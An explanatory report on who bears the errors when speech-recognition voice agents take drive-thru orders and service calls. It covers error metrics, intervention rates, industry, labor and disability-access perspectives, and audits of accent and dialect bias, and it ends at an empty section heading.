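# Who absorbs the errors when speech AI replaces human service workers

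## How speech AI takes an order or a call, and how its errors are counted

A voice agent is a computer system that listens to a person, decides what to do and speaks to complete a task, such as taking a restaurant order or answering a call to a bank. Restaurants, banks and public agencies now use voice agents for work that their employees used to do. Most of these systems rely on automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text. ASR makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others, depending on dialect, accent, age and disability. Somebody has to fix each mistake, pay for it or put up with it. Finding out who does so requires first knowing where the mistakes arise and what the industry's usual statistics count.

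### One order, step by step

Suppose a customer at a burrito restaurant's speaker post says "two chicken burritos no sour cream". Most systems handle this as a cascade, a chain of programs that each work on the previous one's output. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, gives the usual sequence: automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the audio into text, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) reads the text and decides what to do, and a speech synthesizer speaks the reply.

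Errors can start at the microphone, which picks up engines, wind and passengers along with the order. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven speech recognition systems on recordings of real people, some of them degraded in controlled ways. The average error rate was 4.1% on clean recordings of people reading English aloud, 15.8% with a simulated distant microphone, and 15.6% with clipping, the distortion that appears when sound is too loud for the recorder. On spontaneous conversation it was 19.9%, even with no added distortion. The 4.1% figure is a poor guide to drive-thru ordering, which is closer to conversation than to reading aloud.

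The system also has to decide when the customer has finished speaking. If it cuts in too early, the speech recognizer receives half a sentence and sometimes fills in the rest with fluent words the customer never said, which researchers call a hallucination. Tay and colleagues measured hallucination rates between 6% and 12%, depending on the recognizer, on English clips that stopped mid-sentence.

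ASR then transcribes the speech. The most important word in the burrito order is "no", which is one short syllable. If ASR writes "and" instead, every later program works from a transcript that asks for sour cream.

The next program has to turn the text into instructions, and people rarely order in clean sentences. *Transforming NLU with Babylon* (Varzaneh, Voladoddi and colleagues, 2024) describes a drive-thru system built at IBM. In one example, a customer asks for two chocolate chip cookies, hesitates, and switches to two peanut butter cookies in the same turn. The software has to add the first cookies, delete them and add the others. IBM's interpreter reads phonemes, the basic units of sound, while most systems read words. It produced exactly the right order codes for 90% of 5,587 samples from real drive-thrus. The other 10% had at least one error in an item, a quantity or an instruction.

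A language model can also mishandle a call when the text it receives is perfect. *MTVA-Bench* uses no audio, so none of the errors it counts come from ASR. Six of the seven models chose the correct operation at rates within 6.4 points of one another, but their overall scores spanned 24.4 points. Most of that difference came from how they handled the rest of the conversation.

The order then goes into the till, which accepts only the items and options on the menu. Software often fills any gap in the order with a default. In Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), a survey in which people pose as ordinary customers at fast-food chains, one shopper wanted chili as the side of a combo meal. The shopper received and paid for an extra side, and guessed that the AI had defaulted to fries.

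After that the agent reads the order back, or a screen shows it. This is the easiest time for repair, which means fixing a misunderstanding by repeating, rephrasing, correcting, or handing over to a person. Across the 13 chains in the Intouch Insight study, 85.3% of visits included some confirmation, by voice or on a board. But the customer has to notice the mistake, and the system has to recognize the correction, which is often only a word or two. ASR does badly on short phrases. On English utterances of fewer than six words, the recognizers that Tay and colleagues tested had error rates from 38.7% to 73.9%. Those were isolated clips, though, and an agent that has just asked "is that right?" has context that ought to help.

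The last step is the hand-off to an employee. Presto Automation, which sells drive-thru ordering software, tested a version that brings in a restaurant worker only when the program detects that it cannot complete the order, Restaurant Dive reported. This catches silence, gibberish and requests for items that are not on the menu, but it misses the burrito order because "Two chicken burritos and sour cream" is a plausible request.

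A phone call to a bank or an airline goes through the same steps, with a customer database in place of the restaurant's till. But the caller usually has to prove who they are first, and one transcription error at that step can block the rest of the call. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which noise and an unfamiliar accent lead the agent to get the caller's name wrong, so the identity check fails. The agent may ask the caller to spell the name, but it then has to transcribe the letters correctly over the same noise and combine them with what the caller said earlier.

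### Models that work directly on audio

Newer speech-to-speech models take in sound and produce sound without a transcript in between. Hybrid systems also take in sound directly, but they write their reply as text and pass it to a separate synthesizer. Without a transcript, there are no transcription errors to pass on to later programs, and the model has access to tone and hesitation that a transcript leaves out.

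Some evidence suggests that speech-to-speech models handle accents better than cascades. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated customer calls through twelve systems. When the simulated caller had a French accent, cascades completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks on average, and the worst lost 17 points. None of the three speech-to-speech models lost significant accuracy. When background noise was added to the accent, cascades lost 19 points, while the speech-to-speech average changed by no more than 5.

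There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, the callers had synthetic voices, which can be easy to recognize. In tests by Tay and colleagues, OpenAI's recognizer, Whisper, got 3.7% of words wrong on artificial child speech and 21.7% on real children reading the same kind of material. Second, in τ-Voice, which tested only audio-native models and used synthetic callers with several accents, accents reduced performance more than noise or interruptions did. Google's model was nearly unaffected, but xAI's lost 38% of the performance it had shown under clean conditions. So working on audio directly does not by itself protect callers with accents.

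In τ-Voice, audio-native models completed 31% to 51% of customer-service tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic noise, accents and interruptions. A text model completed 85% of the same tasks. The voice models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and later ones may well do better.

These models can also make timing mistakes. In one simulated call, the customer said "give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent stopped mid-sentence to reply. When such a model misunderstands a word, it leaves no intermediate text to inspect, which Tay and colleagues consider a good reason to keep ASR running alongside it.

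### Word error rate

The standard measure of ASR is word error rate (WER). A scorer compares the machine's transcript with a correct one and counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate them, then divides by the number of words (N) the speaker said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Because insertions count, a transcript full of hallucinated words can score above 100%.

WER gives every word the same weight, although some words matter more to an order than others. If a customer says "two chicken burritos no sour cream" and ASR writes "and" for "no", the transcript has one substitution in six words, a WER of 17%, and the order is wrong. If the customer instead says "uh can I get two chicken burritos no sour cream please" and the transcript drops "uh", "can", "I", "get" and "please", it has five deletions in eleven words, a WER of 45%, but the order is still right.

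Some of these errors depend on convention. Tay and colleagues point out that whether a correct transcript should contain "uh" depends on the use and the language, and a scorer who removes fillers from both transcripts before comparing them will report a lower WER for the same software. The sour cream error remains under any convention. Phone lines have the same problem with codes. Bogavelli and colleagues note that one wrong character in a confirmation code barely affects WER but makes the code useless to the caller. They pass a call only if the database ends in exactly the state it should.

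WER is still informative if one checks which words were wrong. Across the seven cascades in *EVA-Bench*, accuracy on names, dates and codes had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion. Cascades that correctly transcribed fewer than 70% of those items completed 37% of tasks, while the others completed 60%.

### Gaps between groups

An error gap is the difference between two groups' error rates. Researchers give it in percentage points or as a ratio, and the two can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented case:

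| | Group A's WER | Group B's WER | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| Newer system | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 3.0 |

The newer system makes 12 errors per hundred words for group B, down from 40. The difference between the two groups' error rates has shrunk by more than half, but the ratio has grown from two to three. If the groups talk equally much, group B's share of all errors has risen from two thirds to three quarters. A vendor who quotes the difference and a critic who quotes the ratio are both telling the truth. The difference measures how much extra repair group B has to do, while the ratio is the better guide to who bears the remaining errors. A single average over all customers would show only the improvement.

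The vocabulary is not settled, so it is worth checking what any published "gap" means. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which the "WER gap" is the difference between the worst and best groups' WERs, divided by the average WER for everybody. If the groups above are the same size, the gap rises from 67% for the older system to 100% for the newer one, so the newer system is less fair by this measure.

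Herron and colleagues also insist on averaging each speaker's errors before averaging over the group. Otherwise one talkative person can dominate the average for everyone who shares their accent. A study needs about 35 people in each group to detect a gap of 10 points when individual speakers typically vary by 15, and recording the same few people for longer does little to make up for having too few speakers. This applies to any comparison of groups, including the 2020 audit of five commercial speech-recognition systems that much later work builds on.

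### Intervention and containment

Companies that run voice agents seldom publish their word error rate (WER). Restaurants tend to report the intervention rate, the share of automated orders in which an employee steps in. At the burger chain Checkers & Rally's, where voice AI takes 1.1 million drive-thru orders a month, orders that need help from the crew have fallen by half since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). Intouch Insight, an outside firm, found in 2025 that 22% of AI-led orders needed an employee. In its 2026 study, the AI took at least part of the order on 92 visits and finished 77 of them, so it failed to finish 16%.

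An order can be wrong without anyone stepping in, like the one with the unwanted side. The rate also doesn't count the customer's own work, although nearly three in ten shoppers in the 2026 study had to repeat part of their order. Intouch Insight's shoppers made 120 visits to restaurants that reportedly used voice AI, and on 28 of them the AI took no part of the order. The 84% rate leaves out those 28 visits. Across all 120, the software finished 64% of orders.

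The rate can also leave out some human interventions. Presto told investors that more than 95% of orders went through without intervention. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that this figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the first version of Presto's own technology, off-site workers, including some in the Philippines and India, read the transcript on a screen and typed in every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed them for about 70% of orders. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

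Call centers use the containment rate, the share of calls that end without reaching a human. It doesn't measure whether the caller got help. Someone who hangs up in frustration counts as contained, and so does someone who accepts a wrong answer and has to call again the next day. A company can raise the rate by making a human harder to reach. A transfer counts as a failure even when it was the right choice. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of fourteen voice-agent setups on several thousand simulated calls, reports how often the agent completed the task separately from how often it transferred the caller.

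### Who can absorb an error

In the earlier example of the burritos with unwanted sour cream, the customer may spot the mistake and repeat the order, scrape the sour cream off, or drive away and not come back. An employee on site may hear the exchange on a headset and break in, or remake the food at the window while the line waits. With a system like Presto's first one, a remote worker may correct the text before the restaurant sees it. The firm may pay for the refund and the second burrito, or lose the sale.

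The same mistake can move from one of these four to another when a company changes its setup. Presto later tried removing the remote workers. Its chief executive argued that they stepped in too often for the AI to learn from unusual orders, and the company warned restaurants in the test that the system would probably do worse at first, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. Mistakes that a remote worker would have caught then went to the crew or the customer. When software replaces the people who take orders and calls, which of the four absorbs its errors, and how much more do those errors affect the customers whose speech it recognizes worst?

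## Four views of who bears the errors

*Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurant operations, phoned a pizzeria to order one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain. The AI assistant kept telling him he wanted two pizzas, despite his repeated corrections. He couldn't easily reach a person, so he went to the restaurant, where employees explained that the system had a bug. The restaurant later fixed it.

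Restaurant chains and the companies that sell them voice agents could point out that the fix helped every later caller. A speech researcher would ask whose voices the system was trained or tested on before it went live. Labor scholars would notice the employees at the counter, who had to explain software they didn't build. An advocate for disabled people would ask about callers who can't go to the restaurant in person.

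### The industry's case

Heather Neary had doubts about voice AI when she became chief executive of Taco John's, a taco chain with about 350 restaurants. Then she worked a six-hour shift at a Minneapolis restaurant that used it. She helped the software two or three times and otherwise just took payments, according to Restaurant Business' *How drive-thru AI made a believer out of Taco John's CEO*. "It made my job boring," she said, meaning it as praise. By her account, the software handles 92% to 94% of drive-thru orders on its own, and an employee takes over for any customer who would rather talk to a person.

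This case compares the software with the employee who would otherwise take the order, and that employee is often doing something else as well. A Taco Bell manager named Eric told DDO Foods that the AI "helps a lot" when his cashiers are on break and he is covering both the front counter and the drive-thru. A colleague, Sandra, mentioned the late shift: "We run very low people at night." In a restaurant like theirs, the alternative to software that mishears some orders is one tired person who probably mishears some too. (Eric did have a complaint, which was that the software takes a while to enter the order.)

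Executives describe the technology as a help to their staff. "It's really about the team members," Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told Restaurant Business. The chain has since reported that the software takes orders at least as quickly as employees do and that restaurants using it keep their workers longer, according to Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*. Neary also says that labor savings aren't the main point. She does mention a gain in sales, because the software offers an extra item every time, while employees with the same training sometimes don't.

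Vendors add that the errors are shrinking. Omilia, which supplies Taco Bell's system, says that general-purpose speech recognition struggles with road noise, regional accents and complicated order changes, and that it designed its product for those conditions. Mystery shoppers found that employees stepped in on 3% of AI-led orders at Bojangles, a customer of the rival vendor Hi Auto, compared with 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*, an unsigned article that favors Hi Auto, attributes the difference to more mature software. If that is right, high error rates are mostly a sign of early deployment.

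The errors also cost little, at least in a restaurant, where an employee wearing a headset can step in and a wrong side dish costs no more than the dish itself. As Susskind's pizzeria illustrates, a company can also correct software once for all its customers, but it has to train each new employee separately.

Chick-fil-A disagrees and will keep people at the speaker. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, told CNBC, "We're not gonna substitute that interaction with technology." His reason is hospitality, and he doesn't say that the software gets orders wrong, so he gives a chain that cares mainly about speed and accuracy no reason to do the same.

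### The speech researchers' case

People who audit speech recognition can accept that it works well for most customers, but they are concerned about who the others are. They find that errors are concentrated among people whose way of speaking is rare in both the software's training recordings and the tests developers run before release.

Allison Koenecke was first author of the 2020 audit of five commercial systems, which measured a gap in error rates between Black and white speakers. In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, she named training data as the most likely cause. The standard recordings came mostly from white speakers and left out features of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. She recommended adding more recordings of varieties like AAE.

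In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 and found no reliable narrowing of the gap. This is one reason they question the optimistic assumption that the gap will close without special effort because newer systems train on vastly more speech. Their explanation involves benchmarks, the standard sets of recordings on which developers score their systems.

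They counted 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports, and only 12 took any account of accent. Developers never left out mainstream US English, the variety that most systems learn from, and usually tested it in several settings, such as phone conversations and books read aloud. They tended to test accented English in fewer settings, if they tested it at all.

This matters because developers use benchmarks both to show that a new system beats the old ones and to check that an update hasn't made a system worse. A team adding languages to its recognizer may accept a slightly worse score in English, but it will check that the score hasn't fallen far. That check covers only the kinds of English in the test. If the test has no Vietnamese-accented English, the same update could make the software much worse for people with Vietnamese accents, and the developers' scores wouldn't show it.

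Larger tests don't solve this if their makers measure size in hours or in languages. VoxPopuli, a widely used collection, has about 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, of which 29 hours are English in a range of European accents. Suppose a developer reports one error rate for a similar mixture, and 2% of the test comes from speakers of one variety. If the error rate for those speakers triples from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises by 0.4 points, which a small improvement for everybody else would hide.

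Metzger and colleagues call the result a "language policy" because the choice of tests puts Mainstream US English first, even though nobody decreed that it should be. They accept that targeted remedies exist but doubt that developers will adopt them without being pushed. So they don't really disagree with Koenecke, who would like companies to use her audit as a benchmark and keep checking themselves against it.

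Some of the burden in this account is never recorded as an error. The *Scientific American* article opens with its Puerto Rican writer, Claudia, finding that Apple's assistant Siri recognizes her name only when she pronounces it the American way. Halcyon Lawrence, a researcher in technical communication who had a Trinidadian accent, told the magazine, "I don't get to negotiate with these devices." Two people who have trouble understanding each other can both adjust, but in her experience only the speaker adjusts when talking to a machine. A restaurant records a success when a customer puts on a different accent and receives the right burrito, and it may not record customers who give up on the software, as Claudia did with Siri.

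### The labor case

Neary's boring shift would worry a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reviews decades of this research on pilots. Pilots who mostly watch an automatic system pay less attention and lose their skills, and people in general are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute. Drive-thru work differs from flying, but it puts the employee in a similar position, half-listening while making food and then taking over an order that has already gone wrong.

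The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people can serve as moral crumple zones for machines. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the force. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

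Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Plant managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

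When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, the rules pushed blame toward the crew. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilots a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilots can be counted as having failed.

Elish says a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, whom someone usually picks. The system's design, certification and press coverage are enough to direct blame at the operator, even if nobody intends that. She says this doesn't always happen. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the software. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time newspapers reported the accidents. Moral crumple zones are more likely when publicity comes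 quickly and when operators can see that something is wrong but lack the information or authority to fix it.

An employee on a headset fits the second condition fairly well. The first fits poorly, because a wrong food order doesn't make the news. In a restaurant, the customer at the window takes the place of publicity, having just been misheard and being able to see the employee but not the vendor. Elish's reasoning can also apply to customers. She describes how other drivers took the blame for running into Google's self-driving cars, though the cars may have been driving in ways those drivers didn't expect. A customer who hears "please speak clearly" is in a similar position.

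Labor researchers have studied this kind of everyday friction mostly at self-checkout machines, so their findings apply to voice agents only by analogy. According to The Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, grocers welcomed the first machines in 1986 as a way to cut labor costs and waiting times. Researchers interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School said shoppers often "take out their frustration with self-checkout machines on the nearest available worker". Workers also reported much more understaffing in stores with self-checkout.

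Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024), in *Pseudo-Automation*, found cashiers doing what the paper calls "relational patchwork", which means smoothing things over with customers so that the machine can stay in use. Their techniques included extra-friendly service and blaming the machine. Blaming the machine is the reverse of what Elish describes, and it suggests that workers can sometimes pass the blame back, though they still have to smooth things over.

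*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes other workers, who finish jobs that software can't, often by the task and often without the customer knowing they exist. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, led a five-year study of such workers in India and the United States.

In one of their examples, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, so his selfie no longer matches the photograph on file and Uber's software suspends his account. In Hyderabad, a woman they call Ayesha compares the two pictures while a timer runs down, decides that they show the same man, and clicks "okay" before his passenger has noticed anything. If a check rejects her answer, she gets no pay and has no real way to complain. So Ayesha absorbs the software's mistake about the driver's face and takes on the risk of making one herself.

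Gray and Suri expect this kind of work to continue because "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans". Once software can do one job, companies attempt a harder one and need people to cover the new gaps, which Gray and Suri call "the paradox of automation's last mile". Software can now do much of the sorting they describe. This is consistent with their argument, since they expected workers to move on to other tasks, but the same expectation makes the paradox hard to test. People disappearing from one task doesn't count against it if they may be needed for another.

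The off-site workers who typed in Presto's drive-thru orders were doing ghost work in this sense. Fortune (2024) reported in April that people were still doing much of the work behind the company's AI. The sociologist Antonio Casilli argued on casilli.fr (2024) that fast-food chains in California had answered workers' demands for better pay by threatening to replace them with AI that was less automated than it seemed.

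Unions argue that workers who still have their jobs bear the errors. Claude Cummings is president of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which represents call center workers among others. In *CWA Is Leading a Worker-Centered Approach to AI and the Future*, he writes that executives promise investors AI will replace skilled workers, but more often union members "correct AI errors" while employers use AI to cut jobs and increase surveillance. CWA economist Dan Reynolds told policymakers that the systems' mistakes make it harder for workers to serve customers, according to Speed Matters' *CWA member briefs policymakers on artificial intelligence at work*.

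Call centers have an odd version of the misplaced blame that Elish describes. CWA's *The Price Workers Pay for Speaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* says that customers, annoyed by AI agents, now mistake human agents for machines because the humans must follow such rigid scripts. Two employees of the outsourcing company Concentrix lost their jobs after speaking to Bloomberg about their working conditions, and the union filed charges alleging unlawful retaliation.

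The union says it isn't against AI and wants workers to have a say in how employers use it. *AI in Context* (Mateescu and Elish, 2019), a study of family farms and grocery stores, similarly recommends looking at how work is "reconfigured, rather than replaced". On this view, counting the jobs the software eliminates misses much of what happens to the jobs that remain.

### The equal-access case

Suppose a phone system understands 95% of callers perfectly and the other 5% not at all. The industry would call that a good system, and a speech researcher would want to know which groups make up the 5%. Advocates for disabled people and for people who speak little English ask whether each person can get the same service as everybody else, so for them the 95% doesn't excuse failing the rest. Federal disability rules already set a similar standard for US public agencies, which must communicate as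 effectively with disabled people as with others.

An average error rate describes each customer's risk only if errors fall at random. If software misheard one order in ten this way, a customer who repeated the order would be misheard twice in a row only one time in a hundred. But someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke is likely to be misheard again, because the second attempt sounds much like the first. Repeating an order is the easiest fix for most people, but it may be useless to those who are misheard most often.

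Some of those people also have the fewest alternatives. Koenecke made this point to Scientific American about people with disabilities who depend on voice recognition and speech-to-text tools, saying the tools will work only for the "subset of the population" that they can understand. Susskind could go to the pizzeria in person, but for someone who can't easily type or travel, the phone may be the only practical way to reach a bank or a benefits office.

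The equal-access test is also stricter than the speech researchers' approach because it applies even to callers who may never show up in an audit, such as someone with an unusual speech disorder. Comparing groups requires enough speakers in each, and some ways of speaking are too rare or too individual for that.

It also leads to a different remedy, which is to give people another way to get help, such as a person who answers, a keypad or a text message. More accurate recognition would help, but it matters less. A company with a mediocre recognizer and an easy route to a human could pass where one with an excellent recognizer and no such route fails.

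The test can also support using machines. McDonald's is trying out a system that takes orders in English and Spanish. A customer who speaks only Spanish has better access with this software than with a crew that speaks only English. The test could therefore require a company to introduce a voice agent in one place and to provide a way to bypass it in another.

### Where they disagree

Many of these claims are compatible. The software could handle more than nine orders in ten, as Neary says, and still fail to handle the orders of the customers Metzger and colleagues identify. The remaining disagreements concern five questions.

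The industry's prediction has come true if recent systems make nearly as few errors for speakers with accents as for everyone else, and the speech researchers are then describing older systems. If gaps persist, or close and then reopen with the next release, the researchers are right that size alone doesn't fix them. The result may differ between the general-purpose recognizers that academics can test and the specialized ones in drive-thrus.

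The industry's case depends even more on how well the employees being replaced understand customers. If hurried employees misunderstand the same accents just as often, the software's uneven error rates leave customers no worse off than before. Human listeners aren't neutral either, and the *Scientific American* article cites research finding that a person's accent affects whether jurors convict. But if employees do much better with the speakers whom software serves worst, replacing them makes service worse for those speakers in particular. This comparison matters less to access advocates' case, since a customer whom neither the employee nor the machine understands still has no service.

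Misheard words don't always lead to failed service. A restaurant menu is short, and a voice agent can often guess the item from a garbled transcript or ask again. If such recoveries are quick and work about equally well for everyone, the industry can accept the speech researchers' error rates and still say they cause little harm. But if a wrong letter in a name locks a caller out of a bank account, small differences in how well the system recognizes different speakers could lead to large differences in the service they get.

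The labor scholars care most about who bears the burden of repair. If workers typically step in only two or three times in a six-hour shift, and the restaurant keeps as many people on the shift as before, the industry is right that errors are a light burden. The labor case is stronger if managers cut staff because of the software, leaving fewer people to handle the failures and the angry customers, or if remote workers turn out to be making the corrections. But customers could also bear most of the burden by repeating themselves, driving back or giving up. That would weaken the industry's case without helping the unions' much.

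The industry has a reasonable argument that firms will fix the gaps without outside pressure, because they lose sales when they mishear customers. Speech researchers can counter that 49 of the 61 evaluations ignored accent. Vendors' interest in voice data also gives some reason for doubt. Krishna Gupta, Presto's chairman, told Restaurant Business that he would like to use "voice biometrics or linguistic patterns" to estimate a customer's gender and perhaps age, to choose which extra items to offer. A company that can estimate these traits could also count its errors by group.

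The incentive is weakest where customers can't leave, as with a benefits office, and where few customers are badly served. A falling error rate doesn't show that the incentive is working, because a restaurant's error rate also falls when the customers it understands worst stop coming. Better evidence would be a firm that measures its errors by group and corrects them before a regulator or court requires it.

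## Error gaps by dialect and accent, and whether newer systems close them

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the software got 35% of the Black speakers' words wrong and 19% of the white speakers' words. The researchers ran their tests in spring 2019, according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, so the companies have had more than seven years to improve. The audit is still useful because it also looked for the cause of the gap, which gives some idea of whether newer software should do better.

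### The 2019 tests

The Black speakers' interviews came from Washington, DC, from Rochester, New York, and from Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and in Humboldt County, California. The researchers extracted clips in which only the interviewee spoke, then matched the two groups' clips by length and the speaker's age and gender. That left 2,141 clips for each group, with 19.8 hours of audio across both groups.

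All five systems made more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. Apple's software transcribed speech as it arrived, while the others seem to have waited for the whole clip, and Koenecke and colleagues suspect that this explains Apple's low accuracy. A voice agent also has to transcribe speech as it arrives, so Apple's result may better reflect the error rates callers would have faced in 2019.

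In 23% of the Black speakers' clips, the five systems got more than half the words wrong on average, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips. The share for Black speakers was about 14 times as high, although their average error rate was less than twice as high. A customer can often fix one wrong word by repeating it, but if most of the words are wrong, the agent may not know what to ask about.

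Error rates were more closely related to how people spoke than to their race. The median error rate for Black speakers was 38% in Princeville, 31% in Washington and 20% in Rochester. The Rochester rate was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. A linguist counted features of African American English in 50 clips from each of the three places. One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." That sentence has five such features in 13 words, including the dropped final consonant of "at" and the use of "done" to mark a completed change. Princeville clips averaged about one feature for every five words, and Rochester clips about one for every 21. The software tended to make more errors on clips with more features. Black men used more of these features than Black women did and had a higher error rate, 41% compared with 30%.

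Part of the gap could come from region, since all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East. The interviewers in Princeville also used cassette tape, which could have contributed. Koenecke and colleagues doubt that region explains much, because error rates rose with the use of AAE features and were similar at the two very different California sites.

### Pronunciation

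Speech recognizers of that period generally had two main parts. An acoustic model estimates which words the sound might contain, and a language model estimates which words are likely to come next, regardless of the sound. Either could have caused the gap. The researchers couldn't look inside the commercial systems, so they tested other language models as substitutes.

They began with vocabulary. Between 98% and 99% of the words that each group spoke appeared somewhere in each system's transcripts, so missing words couldn't explain much. They then ran the human transcripts through three public language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, and measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds the next word easy to predict. For a transcript of N words, x₁ to x_N,

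perplexity = exp( −(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over every word after the first, and P is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If a model gave every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Under GPT-2, perplexity averaged 45 for the Black speakers' clips and 55 for the white speakers' clips. The Black speakers used fewer different words, which probably lowered their perplexity. So the language model should, if anything, have made their speech easier to transcribe.

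A more direct test compared 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and about the same age had both said. All five systems made more errors when the speaker was Black, with an average error rate of 19%, compared with 10% for white speakers. Since the words were the same, the difference must come from how they sounded, including rhythm and pitch as well as pronunciation, or from the recordings themselves.

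Koenecke and colleagues describe the gap on the matched phrases as equally large. The ratio of error rates is close to 2 in both cases, but the gap was 16 percentage points on the full clips and 10 on the matched phrases, because the short phrases were easier for everyone.

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, removed the regional difference by using 16 long-term residents of Washington State, four each from Black, white, Chicanx and Yakama (Native American) communities. Each speaker read words aloud in the sentence "write ___ today", and the researchers ran about four hours of these recordings through four commercial systems in 2022.

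| Speakers' WER | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| Black | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Chicanx | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |

The error rate, averaged over the systems, was 15% for white speakers and between 20% and 23% for the other groups. The study had four people per group, far below the 35 or so that Herron and colleagues recommend for detecting a 10-point gap, so the differences between groups are uncertain. IBM's software, for instance, did equally well with Black and white speakers and much worse with Chicanx speakers, a pattern that a few unusual voices could produce.

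The comparison between companies is more reliable because each system received the same recordings. Amazon's software made fewer errors with each of the three minority groups than the other companies' software made with white speakers. For these 16 people, the choice of company affected the error rate at least as much as the speaker's background did.

Scott and colleagues also looked for the particular sounds behind the errors and singled out two vowel patterns. Some speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, and the software sometimes wrote "cot" when they said "caught". Others pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, and the software mixed up such words. The researchers conclude that pronunciation is the main source of bias and that developers should collect more recordings with these features. They may be right, but their counts give the conclusion little support. Apple's system made 1,854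 errors on the Black speakers' recordings, and only 13 of them coincided with the three features for which the paper gives counts, so the vowel patterns can't account for most of the errors.

### Grammar

The matched-phrase test can't detect any effect of AAE grammar, because it includes only phrases that white speakers also said. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tests for one using 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 speakers. The recordings came from the same collection as the 2020 audit's interviews with Black speakers.

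Mojarad and Tang compared a feature of grammar with a feature of pronunciation. Speakers of African American English (AAE) can leave out "is" or "are" in the present tense, as in "she happy", which linguists call the null copula. Speakers of AAE, and of many other kinds of English, also simplify groups of consonants at the ends of words, so that "test" sounds like "tes'". Leaving out "is" or "are" had the larger effect on the error rate of the whole utterance. Simplified consonants mostly affected the word they occurred in, and raised the utterance's error rate significantly in only one of the five open systems tested. When both features occurred together, their effects added up rather than compounding, though Mojarad and Tang can't rule out a moderate interaction.

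The 2020 audit contains a hint of the same thing. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor", so a language model can give AAE grammar a lower probability even if it predicts Black speakers' words well overall. The average clip in the audit had 47 words, with about 3.5 features of AAE pronunciation and 0.5 features of AAE grammar, so grammar could cause more errors each time it occurs and still account for less of the total gap.

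WER may also exaggerate the harm from errors in transcribing grammar. The human transcripts in this collection leave out "is" when the speaker did, so software that writes "she is happy" gets an error, even though the added word wouldn't matter to a restaurant. But some grammatical errors do change the meaning. Mojarad and Tang cite earlier work in which software may transcribe "be comin'", which describes something that happens regularly, as "became".

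The pronunciation part of the comparison is also less certain. The researchers checked the omitted verbs by hand but used software to decide whether a speaker had simplified a consonant group. The software's labels matched one human judge's 64% of the time and another's 41%, and the two judges matched each other 60%. Mislabeled examples usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

When the study compared two related models, the larger one, or the one trained on ten times as much speech, made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors that came with each feature didn't consistently shrink. These were fairly small models, and the only Whisper model tested was the smallest one OpenAI offers.

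### Sixteen systems over four years

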